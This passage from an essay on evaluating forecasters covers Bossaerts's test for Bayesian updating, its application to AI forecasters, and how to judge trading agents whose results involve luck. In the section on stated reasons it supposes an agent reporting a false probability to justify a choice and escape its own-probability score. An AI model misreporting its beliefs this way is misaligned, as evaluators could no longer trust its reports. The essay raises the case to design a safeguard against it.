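Bossaerts calls a market "efficiently learning" if traders revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and know how likely each piece of news is under each outcome, even if they are wrong about how often each outcome occurs. For example, investors in a new company might misjudge its chance of going bankrupt, but they must know how often healthy and failing companies report bad earnings. This condition is slightly stricter than rational updating, because a forecaster can apply Bayes' rule while being wrong about how likely the news is under each outcome.

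Bossaerts argues that mistaken expectations are "no sign of irrationality". Many events that move markets are rare or new, such as Hong Kong's return to China or the launch of a common European currency, so traders can't learn their probabilities from past frequencies. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms of rational choice also don't require correct beliefs. A person who obeys them acts on a consistent set of probabilities, which need not match the real ones.

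Bossaerts argues that the rational-expectations forecast is right only if everyone else is rational too. A trader who expects other people to make mistakes may do better by departing from it, so a defender of rational expectations can't assume that understanding economics is enough for traders to work out the right forecast.

### The inverse-probability test

The contract discussed earlier pays a dollar if an event happens. The prior probability of the event is 1/4, and good news arrives with probability 1/2 if the event is going to happen and 1/3 if it isn't. The price rises to 1/3 after good news and falls to 1/5 without it.

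Now look only at cases in which the event happened. Good news arrived in half of them, so the average later price is 4/15, or about 0.267. This is higher than 1/4, although nobody made a mistake. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) explains that each new observation raises, on average, the probability that a correct updater gives to the truth. But the average of the inverse price hasn't changed:

1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 5 = 4

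Suppose instead that traders start with a prior of 1/2, while the event still happens only a quarter of the time. The price now goes to 0.6 after good news and to 3/7, or about 0.43, without it. Over all cases, the average price falls from 0.5 to 0.493, and it would keep falling as more news arrived. Among cases in which the event happened, the average inverse price still doesn't change from its starting value of 2:

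1/2 × 5/3 + 1/2 × 7/3 = 2

To see why this always works, let p be the old probability and q the new one. Let f be the chance of a particular piece of news if the event is going to happen, and g its chance if the event isn't. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p/q = p + (1 − p) × g/f

When the event happens, each piece of news arrives with probability f, so averaging over the news multiplies each g/f by f and leaves g. The g's add up to 1, so the average of p/q is p + (1 − p) = 1, whatever p was. Bossaerts (2004), in *Filtering Returns for Unspecified Biases in Priors when Testing Asset Pricing Theory*, states the result more generally, for the probability a learner gives to the true value of any unknown quantity.

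Bayes' rule multiplies the odds against the event by a number that depends only on the news. A wrong prior makes the odds wrong by the same factor at every date, so it can't create a trend.

Selecting cases by their outcome removes the effect of the prior here, although it usually ruins a test, as in survivorship bias. Over all cases, the mix of good and bad news depends on how often the event happens, so traders who are wrong about that frequency find the news surprising on average. Among cases in which the event happened, the mix depends only on what kind of news precedes such events, which traders who learn efficiently know.

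Bossaerts uses the result to define a corrected return, (q − p)/q, which divides the price change by the later price instead of the earlier one. In the first example, the ordinary returns are +33% and −20%, while the corrected returns are +25% and −25%, which average zero. Over-reaction makes the average negative, and under-reaction makes it positive. If traders counted the news twice, the price would go to 0.43 or 0.16, the average inverse price would rise from 4 to 4.33, and the average corrected return would be −8%.

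### Microsoft shares in Iowa

The University of Iowa ran an internet market in which people traded contracts of this kind. Each month, a "High" contract paid a dollar if Microsoft's share price finished above a cutoff, and a "Low" contract paid a dollar if it didn't. Bossaerts calculated average daily returns over sixteen months:

| Contracts | Measure | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
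| All High contracts | Ordinary return | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Winning contracts | Ordinary return | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| Winning contracts | Corrected return | −3.2% | 2.2% |

If traders ignore risk and have rational expectations, the ordinary return on all High contracts should average zero. It was about 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is some evidence that their beliefs were wrong. The return on winning contracts was higher still, as survivorship predicts. The corrected return didn't differ significantly from zero, so the test showed no clear fault in how traders updated.

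The sample covers only sixteen months, however, and the 95% interval for the corrected return runs from about −8% to +1.5%, so traders could have over-reacted substantially. Bondarenko and Bossaerts (2000), in *Expectations and Learning in Iowa*, studied the university's financial contracts more fully. They also found that traders updated according to Bayes' rule but violated rational expectations, because their beliefs did not match the actual distribution of outcomes.

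Bossaerts found a similar split in options on the S&P 500 share index from 1991 to 1995. Across all the options, those priced below about $9 tended to lose value the next day and more expensive ones tended to gain, which shouldn't happen if investors have rational expectations and ignore risk. In the 40 four-week periods when the option ended up worth something, the corrected return, weighted by the option's payoff, averaged 0.4%. But the standard error was 11.4%, so the test could easily have missed an average over-reaction of 20%.

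A much larger study shows that markets can fail the test. *Ipo Post-Issue Markets* (Bossaerts and Hillion, 2001) followed 4,848 American companies that first sold shares to the public between 1975 and 1995. Investors started with biased beliefs about the risk of default but then learned rationally, except about shares first sold for less than $6. An earlier version, *IPO Post-Issue Markets* (1997), found that the market "clearly over-reacts" to news about the fate of low-priced shares.

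Market prices also include payment for risk, which the evaluator has to remove using a model. In *Statistical Arbitrage and Securities Prices*, Bondarenko (2003) derived a related restriction that requires fewer assumptions about how markets set prices and also allows for mistaken beliefs. If an AI forecaster states its probabilities directly, the evaluator doesn't need to adjust for risk.

### Is a wrong prior a fault?

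A forecaster can pass this test and still be nearly useless. In the example with a prior of 1/2, the forecaster's expected Brier score after the news is 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A forecaster with the right prior would score 0.183.

Bossaerts's defence of mistaken priors is also weaker when similar questions recur. The prior for the two-hundredth question should reflect how the first 199 turned out. If such events happen a quarter of the time, a forecaster that always starts at 50% has failed to learn from its own record. The test can't detect this failure because it uses only the revisions within each question. The defence is much more convincing for an event like Hong Kong's return to China, which had no comparable record.

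Even correct updating can't fix a prior that gives the truth no chance. *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) compares Bayesian investors with investors who follow a "no-regret" rule, which aims only to do about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. If a Bayesian's prior gives the correct model no chance, their share of the market's wealth almost surely shrinks toward zero. If the prior gives the correct model some chance and the Bayesian updates correctly, the no-regret investors lose market share to the Bayesian instead.

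A wrong prior is easier to repair than faulty updating, so it is useful to separate the two even for an evaluator who considers a wrong prior a serious fault. In the example, traders start with odds of 1 to 1 when the right odds are 1 to 3. Dividing all their later odds by 3 corrects their probability forecasts, changing 0.6 to 1/3 and 0.43 to 1/5. In the log-odds correction for AI systems, this means changing a and leaving b at 1.

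### Testing an AI forecaster

The evaluator needs at least two forecasts for each question, both made before anyone knew the answer. For questions that resolved yes, the relevant probability is the system's forecast. For those that resolved no, it is one minus the forecast. The evaluator then calculates the corrected revision, 1 − (earlier probability / later probability):

| Forecasts | Answer | Probability given to the right answer | Corrected revision |
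|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, then 60% | Yes | 40%, then 60% | +0.33 |
| 70%, then 80% | No | 30%, then 20% | −0.50 |
| 20%, then 10% | No | 80%, then 90% | +0.11 |

These average −0.02, but three questions are too few to tell us much about the system. If the system revises a forecast many times, the evaluator should average the corrected revisions within each question, then test whether the average across questions differs from zero. The evaluator still needs to cluster related questions. If all the news were as weak as in Bossaerts's example, an evaluator would need about 280 independent questions that resolved yes for an 80% chance of detecting a system that counts the news twice.

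Including questions that resolved no is important. Suppose the "good news" is worthless and arrives half the time whether or not the event will happen, but the system still believes the original likelihoods. It passes on events that happened, because it is right about how often the news precedes them. On events that didn't happen, the average inverse of the probability it gave to no rises from 1.33 to 1.375, which shows that the system over-reacts to the news.

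The evaluator must leave out the final outcome. Adding it would raise the probability of every right answer to 100%, which would look like under-reaction. News that settles a question early causes the same problem. In the earlier example of the politician and the gaffe, a correct forecast rises every day in every case where the politician wins. Bossaerts says the test can tolerate a small chance of such news, but it is unsuitable for many questions about sudden disasters. This problem can only make a system seem to under-react, so it can't explain a finding of over-reaction.

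Nearly conclusive news is troublesome in small samples. Suppose a system gives an event a 50% chance. A damaging report then appears in half the cases in which the event won't happen, but in only 1% of those in which it will. The correct forecast is 2% after a report and 66% without one. Among events that happen, the average inverse is

0.01 × 51 + 0.99 × 1.505 = 2

However, a sample of fifty such cases has about a 60% chance of containing no report, and the average inverse then falls to 1.5. The test allows for a sample with too few of the events themselves, but it has its own peso problem when the sample lacks a rare kind of news.

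If a system forecasts exactly zero for something that then happens, the inverse of that forecast is infinite. A system that knew the correct likelihoods would never give such a forecast, so a single case would be enough to fail the system. But it may have rounded down from 0.4%. If the evaluator replaces the zero with a small number, the result depends on which number they choose. For example, if one forecast in a hundred goes from 50% to zero, treating the zero as 1% lowers the average corrected revision by 0.49, while treating it as 0.1% lowers it by 5. It is better to ask for more precise probabilities from the start.

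Measurement noise also matters most at low probabilities. If a judge rates a true belief of 20% as 15% half the time and 25% the other half, the average of the inverse belief is 5.33 instead of 5. This noise produces almost as much apparent over-reaction as counting the news twice does in Bossaerts's example.

The most demanding condition is that the system's estimate of how informative the evidence is must be correct. If it wrongly treats a reliable source as possibly unreliable, it can fail the test even though it applies Bayes' rule perfectly to that belief. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that distrust of this kind also breaks the ordinary martingale property. The test therefore allows for mistaken beliefs about how often events happen, but not about sources. Whether the mistake is irrational is equally debatable in both cases.

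People who choose the evidence can also break this condition. If they already know the outcome, they may pick articles that point toward it, and a system that responds sensibly to those articles will seem to under-react. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) found that such selection substantially inflated a common measure of how well models update, and that checking the articles' content did not reveal the problem.

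For a single question, an evaluator can use a simpler rule based on the starting probability divided by the current one. This ratio is never negative, and for a correct updater it averages at most 1 among events that happen, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A system that starts at 60% should therefore fall to 3% or lower in at most 5% of cases where the event happens. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) use the same ratio in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* to build intervals that remain valid however often a researcher checks the data.

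### What is known about language models

No published study appears to have applied Bossaerts's test to a language model. The Martingale Score study by He et al. came closest, but it did not separate questions by outcome, so a wrong prior could affect its results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) looked separately at prediction-market questions that resolved yes and found that models usually gave lower probabilities than the market. That comparison can't test updating, because it doesn't follow each model's forecasts over time. It also makes caution look like a fault, because a confident yes was always right on those questions.

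Other experiments suggest that models can have wrong priors and still update well. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), every model tested initially gave heads too high a probability, and larger models were no better, but, as the title indicates, enough flips could correct this. Atkinson (2025) found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule.

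Current models update very well when they know the likelihoods. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave models a prior and the contents of several urns, then showed them evidence about which urn a chip had come from. Nine of ten configurations combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose final belief was off by more than 0.25 in log-odds in a fifth of sessions.

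Models do less well when they have to supply the likelihoods themselves. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked two models for their priors and likelihoods, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities these implied. The probabilities the models later reported were consistently lower than the calculated ones.

Real news is harder still because a forecaster must also decide which reports matter. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, small models' revisions often agreed less with human forecasters' when the models were given the full series of news reports instead of only the latest. The models treated minor fluctuations as meaningful even when the humans' forecasts stayed the same. If those fluctuations really were uninformative, these models would fail Bossaerts's test no matter how good their starting forecasts were.

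## How should an AI agent's decision be judged when the outcome was partly luck?

Many AI systems now act on their forecasts, for example by trading shares, and people tend to judge them by what they gain or lose. Suppose an agent pays 1 per period for insurance against a 2% chance of losing 100. The expected loss is 2, so each purchase is worth 1 more than it costs. Over thirty periods, there is a 55% chance (0.98^30) that the loss never comes. The agent has then spent 30 and received no payout. A rival that sold the same insurance has earned 30, although its expected result was a loss of 30.

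The usual adjustment for risk makes the comparison worse. The Sharpe ratio divides an agent's average return above the safe rate by the standard deviation of its returns. If no large loss occurs during the record, the seller earns exactly 1 every period, so its measured standard deviation is zero and its Sharpe ratio is infinite, even though the true standard deviation is 14 per period. A longer record helps, but slowly. Even after 300 periods, an agent that never insured is ahead of the buyer about 6% of the time.

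As with the twenty banks, a record without losses is only weak evidence that the risk was lower. Thirty periods without a loss are about 1.6 times as likely at a risk of 0.5%, where the insurance wouldn't be worth buying, as at 2%.

### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people let a result affect their view of a decision even when they already know everything the decision maker knew. They called this outcome bias. In their first experiment, 20 students rated the thinking behind medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose an operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

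Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among people who said outcomes should not count, it raised them by 0.64. Telling evaluators to ignore the outcome therefore probably won't be enough, and hiding it from them is safer.

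Baron and Hershey also found that people thought less of a gamble when the rejected option turned out well. The insurance buyer faces this comparison in every period without a loss, because going uninsured would have saved the premium.

Outcomes are still useful when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept that it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision behind a bad outcome when there is no other information. Outcomes can also improve estimates of the odds for similar decisions later. But an AI agent's logs can show much of what it knew, so the evaluator has less reason to infer the quality of a decision from its result.

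### Ninety-one trading runs

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) shows how much luck a trading record can contain. In its benchmark, rta-bench-1, language models trade the shares of 56 large American companies through the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of January to November 2026. Every fifth trading day, the model reads prices, indicators and headlines and decides what to buy and sell. Six models, none among the strongest available, completed 91 runs.

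Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the gap between the best and worst models' average returns was 8.7 points. If the variation is roughly normal, an evaluator needs about five runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, and about 21 for a gap of 4 points. Extra runs average out only the model's own randomness. Every run trades through the same market history, so extra runs can't show how the model would have done if the 2020 crash had lasted two years.

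Wang's first remedy is to separate skill from exposure to the market, using a regression on each run's daily returns:

return above the safe rate = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + residual

The b's measure how closely the agent's returns followed the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Alpha is the average return that these don't explain. In 2022, for example, all six models lost less than an S&P 500 fund, which fell 18.6%. On average they had only 44% of their money in shares, so their smaller losses aren't necessarily evidence of skill.

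No run had a significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the typical standard error was 7.2 points a year and an alpha had to be at least about 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models' choice of shares probably added nothing.

Wang also compared each of 9,101 purchases and sales with random choices. A program replaced each share with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. Luck that affects a whole market or industry largely cancels out of this comparison. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the runs averaged 54. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, so an evaluator who saw only the top seven would have reported that those agents were skilled.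 Twenty trading days after the decisions, the shares the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of the index fund, and those they had sold were 0.94% ahead.

To find out whether the models relied on memory, Wang ran each period both with real names and dates and with disguised ones. GPT-5.6 Luna remembered 2022 well. When it was given no data, its guesses about how shares had moved had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. But real names didn't improve its forecasts, and the runs with real names mostly just held more shares.

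Wang checked for leakage by replaying the models' recorded answers in copies of the market where everything after a chosen day was random. If the information shown to the model before that day changed, it included something from the future. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions. When the days were instead set at fixed points in the period, the check missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs.

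These remedies would not expose the insurance seller if its record contained no disasters. Its steady income doesn't depend on the market, so the regression would count all of it as alpha. Comparing its choices with random ones from the same days wouldn't reveal the risk either, because no disaster happened on those days.

Some of Wang's own conclusions depend heavily on outcomes. In 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its low and 42% at the end of June. Wang describes this as selling near the bottom and buying back late. If the market had kept falling, the same sales would have looked prudent, and there was only one crash to learn from. Wang also reports that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent in 2020 and 2026, but gives only the rule's returns, without the tests applied to the agents.

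In a smaller study, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash. This raised its return by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020, so the same policy looks wise or foolish depending on the year. It was much easier to establish that the agent obeyed, because its share of money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by 36.7 points on average.

### Forecasts and bets

An agent can lose money with good forecasts. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and has a 60% chance of paying a dollar. Every purchase has a positive expected profit. If the agent stakes 20% of its money each time, its typical wealth grows by about 2% per bet, but if it stakes 40%, its typical wealth slowly shrinks. The 20% comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising long-run growth. With a probability p and a price q, it recommends staking this share of one's money:

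(p − q) / (1 − q)

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated forecasting skill from betting skill by replaying one agent's archived Polymarket forecasts under five betting rules. A rule that staked more when the forecast was further above the price lost 55.5% of the money staked. A rule that rejected doubtful trades and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount gained 15.9%. Since the forecasts were identical, the difference came entirely from the betting.

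That doesn't make the winning rule a good one, because the archive contained only 59 decisions. With equal stakes, the same trades lost 4.7%, so the profit depended on betting more on the trades that did well. The forecasts were also poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. An investor who saw only the 15.9% gain would not have suspected this.

Trading very little can also look like skill. In *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), an agent that traded at random lost 0.13% of its money over four replayed events, while an agent built on GPT-4.1-nano, a small and old model, lost 2.77%. But the GPT-4.1-nano agent traded 25 times as many contracts and lost slightly less per contract (5.3 cents, compared with 6.2).

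Even the evaluator's assumptions about how orders are carried out can change the ranking. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) tested twelve trading policies on the same simulated prices, first with near-ideal execution and then with ordinary delays and costs. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the two rankings was 0.82 in calm markets and 0.21 in volatile ones, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. These rankings used Sharpe ratios calculated from only twelve returns. Rankings by total return were more stable, with an agreement of 0.70 in volatile markets.

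### When the best forecast is deliberately too high

A sound forecast can be deliberately higher or lower than the average outcome. Suppose an agent forecasts how many meals a canteen will need, and a missing meal costs four times as much as a wasted one. If demand is normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best forecast is about 117, because demand will be below that number 80% of the time. Demand will then be about 17 meals below the forecast on average, and after twenty days a standard test would typically show a bias nearly four standard errors from zero.

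Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, describe unequal costs with a loss function:

loss = [α + (1 − 2α) × 1{e < 0}] × |e|^p

Here e is the forecast error, and 1{e < 0} is 1 if the forecast was too high and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore has a weight of α when the forecast is too low and 1 − α when it is too high. The exponent p determines how quickly the loss grows with the size of the error. Setting α to 0.5 and p to 2 gives ordinary squared error, apart from a constant factor. The canteen's costs correspond to α = 0.8 and p = 1.

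Elliott and colleagues tested the rationality of 108 professional forecasters of growth in America's nominal output. Ninety of them forecast too little growth on average. The usual test, which treats forecasting too high and too low as equally bad, rejected rationality for 29 of the 108 at the 5% level. When the test allowed each forecaster to consider one error worse than the other, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, which is what chance would produce if all of them were rational. A modest preference for guessing too low was enough to explain the forecasts. But each forecaster's record was short, so the more flexible test could easily have missed real irrationality.

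An evaluator who can choose α freely can excuse bad forecasts as easily as one who can choose the prior freely. If the only evidence is that the forecasts were too high on average, some α will always justify them. The test therefore has to use other information the forecaster had. When p is 1, the share of forecasts that turn out too high should equal α in every situation the forecaster could recognise. If the canteen agent forecasts too many meals on 95% of Mondays but only 65% of Fridays, no single α explains both.

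The results also depend on which information the evaluator includes. Lee and Wang (2025), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, chose this information automatically. They estimated nearly equal losses from over- and underprediction for forecasts of real output and prices, but clearly unequal losses for consumption and investment. Grolmusz (2023) reports a serious identification problem with α, so the data may not be enough to determine its value.

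An AI developer can avoid the estimation by writing down beforehand how bad each kind of error is. It is even better to ask the agent for honest probabilities and use a separate rule to turn them into decisions. For instance, if missing a failure is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the rule should issue a warning whenever the chance of failure exceeds 5%. Most of the warnings may then be false alarms even if the agent's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

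### When people heed the warning

A warning can look false because someone acted on it. Suppose an agent gives a pump a 40% chance of failing within a month unless someone repairs it. The operator repairs it, and it keeps running. The forecast applied only if nobody repaired the pump, so the pump's survival is almost no evidence against it. Scoring only the warnings that operators ignored only partly solves the problem, since they probably ignore the least convincing ones. An evaluator can instead ask for one forecast that assumes no action and another that allows for the likely response.

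Even the forecast that allows for the response can look biased. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, model a forecaster whose client acts on the forecast, such as the staff of a central bank:

inflation = θ + action + noise

action = x × (target − the bank's estimate of θ)

The average inflation that would occur without any action is θ. The staff know it, and the bank infers it from their forecast. The strength of the bank's response is x, and the staff know its mean μ and variance τ² but not its exact value. They want only to minimise their squared error. The further their forecast is from the target, the larger the bank's response, and a larger response makes inflation harder to predict because x is uncertain. The staff therefore do best by forecasting a number closer to the target than the inflation they expect. When the bank understands this and τ² is at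 most 1/4, the average error is

½ × (1 − √(1 − 4τ²)) × (θ − target)

Suppose the target is 2%, θ is 6%, μ is 0.5 and x has a standard deviation of 0.4. The staff expect the bank's action to bring inflation down to 4%, but they forecast 3.2%. The bank knows how they choose their forecasts, so it correctly infers that θ is 6%. If the staff had forecast 4%, the bank would have inferred that θ was 8.7% and acted too strongly, and inflation would have averaged 2.7%.

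In this example, regressing outcomes on forecasts gives a slope of 1.67, so an evaluator would call the staff timid. If the bank on average did exactly enough to reach its target (μ = 1), the slope would be 0 and the forecasts would look uninformative, even though the bank relied on them to control inflation. The bias disappears if the staff can predict the response exactly.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare the model with year-ahead inflation forecasts from the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee that sets interest rates. They used ten-year windows ending between 1980 and 2019. The average error kept the same sign for long periods and then reversed. The slope was near 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, became significantly negative by the mid-2000s, and was later indistinguishable from 0. Rossi and Sekhposyan had interpreted a similar pattern as a breakdown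 of rationality.

The model is another possible explanation, and Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim it is the only one. It can produce large, zero or negative slopes depending on μ and τ², so the fact that it can match the Greenbook's changing slope is only weak evidence for it. Independent estimates of how strongly and how predictably the committee responded would test it better. The Greenbook forecasts also assume a path for interest rates, so some of their errors may have occurred just because the committee chose a different path.

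### Scoring the decision instead of the result

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by having the agent record its decision before anyone knows the outcome. The record should contain the information it had, the options it considered, the probabilities it gave to their results and its objective. The evaluator can then calculate

decision score = expected value of the chosen option − expected value of the best available option

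The best possible score is 0, whatever happens afterwards. The choice of probabilities matters, so it is worth calculating the score twice. Using the agent's own probabilities shows whether its action made sense given its beliefs. Using an independent estimate, also fixed in advance, shows whether those beliefs led it to a poor choice. These are the totals for the insurance example over thirty quiet periods, if the independent estimate is 2%:

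| Agent | Money gained or lost | Score with its own probability | Score with the independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, believing the risk is 2% | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells, believing the risk is 0.5% | +30 | 0 | −30 |
| Sells, believing the risk is 2% | +30 | −30 | −30 |

The two sellers made the same profit, but one needs a better estimate of the risk and the other needs to act on the estimate it already has. To check whether the probabilities are accurate, the evaluator still has to pool many decisions, allowing for the smaller effective sample size when they depend on the same events.

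The record should include the objective because expected money isn't always the right measure. An agent that would go bankrupt if it lost 100 might reasonably pay 3 for the insurance. The agent that staked 40% of its money on each contract had a higher expected profit than the one that staked 20%, but staking that much was a bad choice for an owner who wanted long-run growth.

An agent can also score well even if it considered a poor list of options or based its probabilities on too little research. Baron and Hershey note that a bad outcome draws attention to alternatives and information that the decision maker neglected, but the criticism is just as valid after a good outcome. A reviewer who doesn't know the result can look for these omissions either way. The records needed for this review are practical to keep. For example, Arora and Malpani's benchmark saves what the agent saw at every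 step, each tool call and its result, and the time.

### What if the agent's stated reasons are not its real ones?

A language model's stated reason for a decision may not be the actual reason. An evaluator can check by removing the information the model cites, as Wang did with news headlines. In the comparison runs, 29% of decisions cited news as the reason. Without the headlines, average returns changed by only −0.3 points (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7), and the individual decisions were no worse.

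That result shows that the news wasn't measurably useful, but the agents may still have been honest about using it. Without headlines, GPT-5.6 Luna held 13.9 points more of its money in shares and Gemini 3.5 Flash held 6.4 points less, so the headlines did seem to affect what they did. But the agents sold 31.4% of the shares they held that had recent bad news when they could see the headlines, and 31.2% when Wang hid them, apparently because they were reacting to prices. An agent that blamed a bad headline for a sale might therefore have made the same sale without it. To test a stated reason, an evaluator can remove or change it and rerun the decision several times, since decisions vary randomly between runs.

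The decision score depends more on the agent's probabilities than on its explanations. If a fixed rule outside the model sets each stake from the stated probability, as in the replay by Wang and colleagues, the recorded probability certainly determined the bet. If the model chooses its own stakes, the evaluator can check whether they match its stated probabilities. Under the replay's quarter-Kelly rule, an agent that pays 50 cents for a contract and says the contract has a 60% chance of paying out should stake 5% of its money. If it stakes 15%, it is acting as though the chance were 80%.

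An agent could still state a false probability to justify its choice. The insurance seller could report a risk of 0.5% while believing it was 2%, and still get a perfect own-probability score. Its Brier score wouldn't reliably reveal this, because the lower forecast scores better whenever the record contains no losses. The independent estimate is a stronger safeguard if the agent can't influence it.

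## When does the rational explanation stop being credible?

After one year without a bank failure, a defender of the 5% forecasts can say that a banking crisis was possible but didn't happen. The defender can say the same after thirty years, and can use an unusual prior to explain any other way the forecasts look wrong. Behavioural economists, who explain economic behaviour by systematic errors in human judgement, object that no evidence could refute such a defence.

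*Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper on diagnostic expectations, fitted a model of over-reaction to 20 series of professional forecasts covering 16 economic variables. The estimate of over-reaction was significantly positive in 17 of the series. On average, the predictable part of the error was about as large as the rational response to news. A rational explanation would have to account for over-reaction in variables as different as housing starts, government spending and bond yields. But nine of the 20 series are interest rates or bond yields, which tend to move together, so the evidence is less broad than it looks.

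According to the theory, people exaggerate real patterns, so they should over-react less when shocks to a series last longer, because a rational forecaster already revises a lot and there is less room to over-react. Forecasters did over-react less for the more persistent series, which a general appeal to bad luck would not predict. Twelve of the 16 variables tend to rise and then fall back, and the forecasters exaggerated these reversals too. Some biases, such as the repeated overestimates of interest rates, remain in out-of-sample tests.

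Bordalo and colleagues accept that forecasters with the wrong model of the economy would also make predictable errors. But they argue that people who exaggerate persistence and reversals have evidently noticed them. This argument rules out forecasters who ignore persistence and reversals, but not those who have learned about them and misjudge their size.

### How big does the excuse have to be?

A defender who blames a missing disaster should have to say how likely it was. Suppose outcomes are higher than forecast by an average of m in a record without the disaster, and the disaster would have lowered the outcome by L. It excuses the whole error only if the forecaster gave it a probability of

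p = m / L

For example, an AI system forecasts a factory's monthly output, and for three years its forecasts are too low by an average of 2% of normal output. Its developer says that it was allowing for a breakdown:

| Output lost in the breakdown | Monthly probability needed | Chance of 36 months without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% | 23% |
| 100% | 2% | 48% |

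To explain the error, a small breakdown would have to be so likely that its absence is hard to believe. A total shutdown could explain it and still be rare enough that its absence is believable, so the evaluator should check what probability the system gave a shutdown beforehand. If it said 0.1% a month, the risk of a shutdown explains 0.1 points of the 2-point error, and the other 1.9 points need another explanation. The rational explanation can be partly right, as it was for the currency traders Lewis studied, whose learning explained about half of their error. The evaluator can only check this if someone asked the system about shutdowns, so it is worth collecting such probabilities along with the main forecasts.

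The evaluator can similarly calculate how strong a prior the rational explanation needs. Suppose a system's initial estimate of how often an event happens is 20 points too low, and it sees the result of every question. If its prior carries as much weight as k earlier questions, its average error after n results is 20k/(k + n) points. To still be 7 points too low after 200 results, the system would need a prior with the weight of about 108 questions. Anyone defending the system as rational then has to explain what experience could have justified so much confidence in a wrong estimate.

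### Checking the excuse against option prices

In finance, the evaluator can sometimes use market prices to put an upper limit on the size of the missing disaster. In the carry trade, investors borrow in a currency with a low interest rate and lend in one with a high rate. They lose money if the high-rate currency falls far enough. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, calculated that an equal bet on each of up to 20 currencies would have earned about 4.8% a year from 1976 to 2009, before trading costs. Its Sharpe ratio (excess return divided by volatility) was 0.91, compared with 0.37 for American shares. The obvious explanation is that these profits compensated investors for the risk of a currency crash that never came.

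Burnside and colleagues tested this with currency options, which give an investor the right to buy or sell a currency at a fixed price. Adding the right option to each trade caps the loss. If traders feared an enormous crash, this protection should have cost most of the profit. For six currencies from 1987 to 2009, the trade earned 2.96% a year without options and 1.58% with them.

To turn this into a size for the disaster, let M be the value investors place on an extra dollar, which is higher in bad times. Neither version of the trade requires money up front, so its gains and losses, weighted by M, should cancel:

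(1 − p) × average of (M × profit) in ordinary months + p × M′ × profit in the disaster = 0

Here p is the monthly probability of the disaster and M′ is the value of a dollar when it happens. Both are the same with and without options, so dividing one equation by the other removes them:

loss in disaster = capped loss × (weighted profit without options / weighted profit with options)

The capped loss averaged 1.05% of the amount bet, and the implied loss without options was 2.16%, with a standard error of 0.59. That is small for a crash, given that the portfolio with the larger set of currencies lost 8.9% in March 1991 alone.

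Such a small loss can justify the profits only if it comes when investors desperately need money. Burnside and colleagues set p, the monthly probability of a disaster, at 0.14%, based on research into how often economies suffer disasters. At that probability, an extra dollar would have to be worth 93 times as much to investors in the disaster as in ordinary months. If p were 1.1%, it would have to be worth only 12 times as much, but the chance of having no disaster in the 268 months would have been just 5%.

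Whether 93 is believable depends on how much the disaster would reduce investors' spending. In a common model, the value of a dollar is proportional to spending raised to the power −γ, where γ measures risk aversion. If the disaster halved spending, γ would have to be about 6.5, which many economists would accept. If spending fell by only 30%, γ would have to be nearly 13, which fewer would accept.

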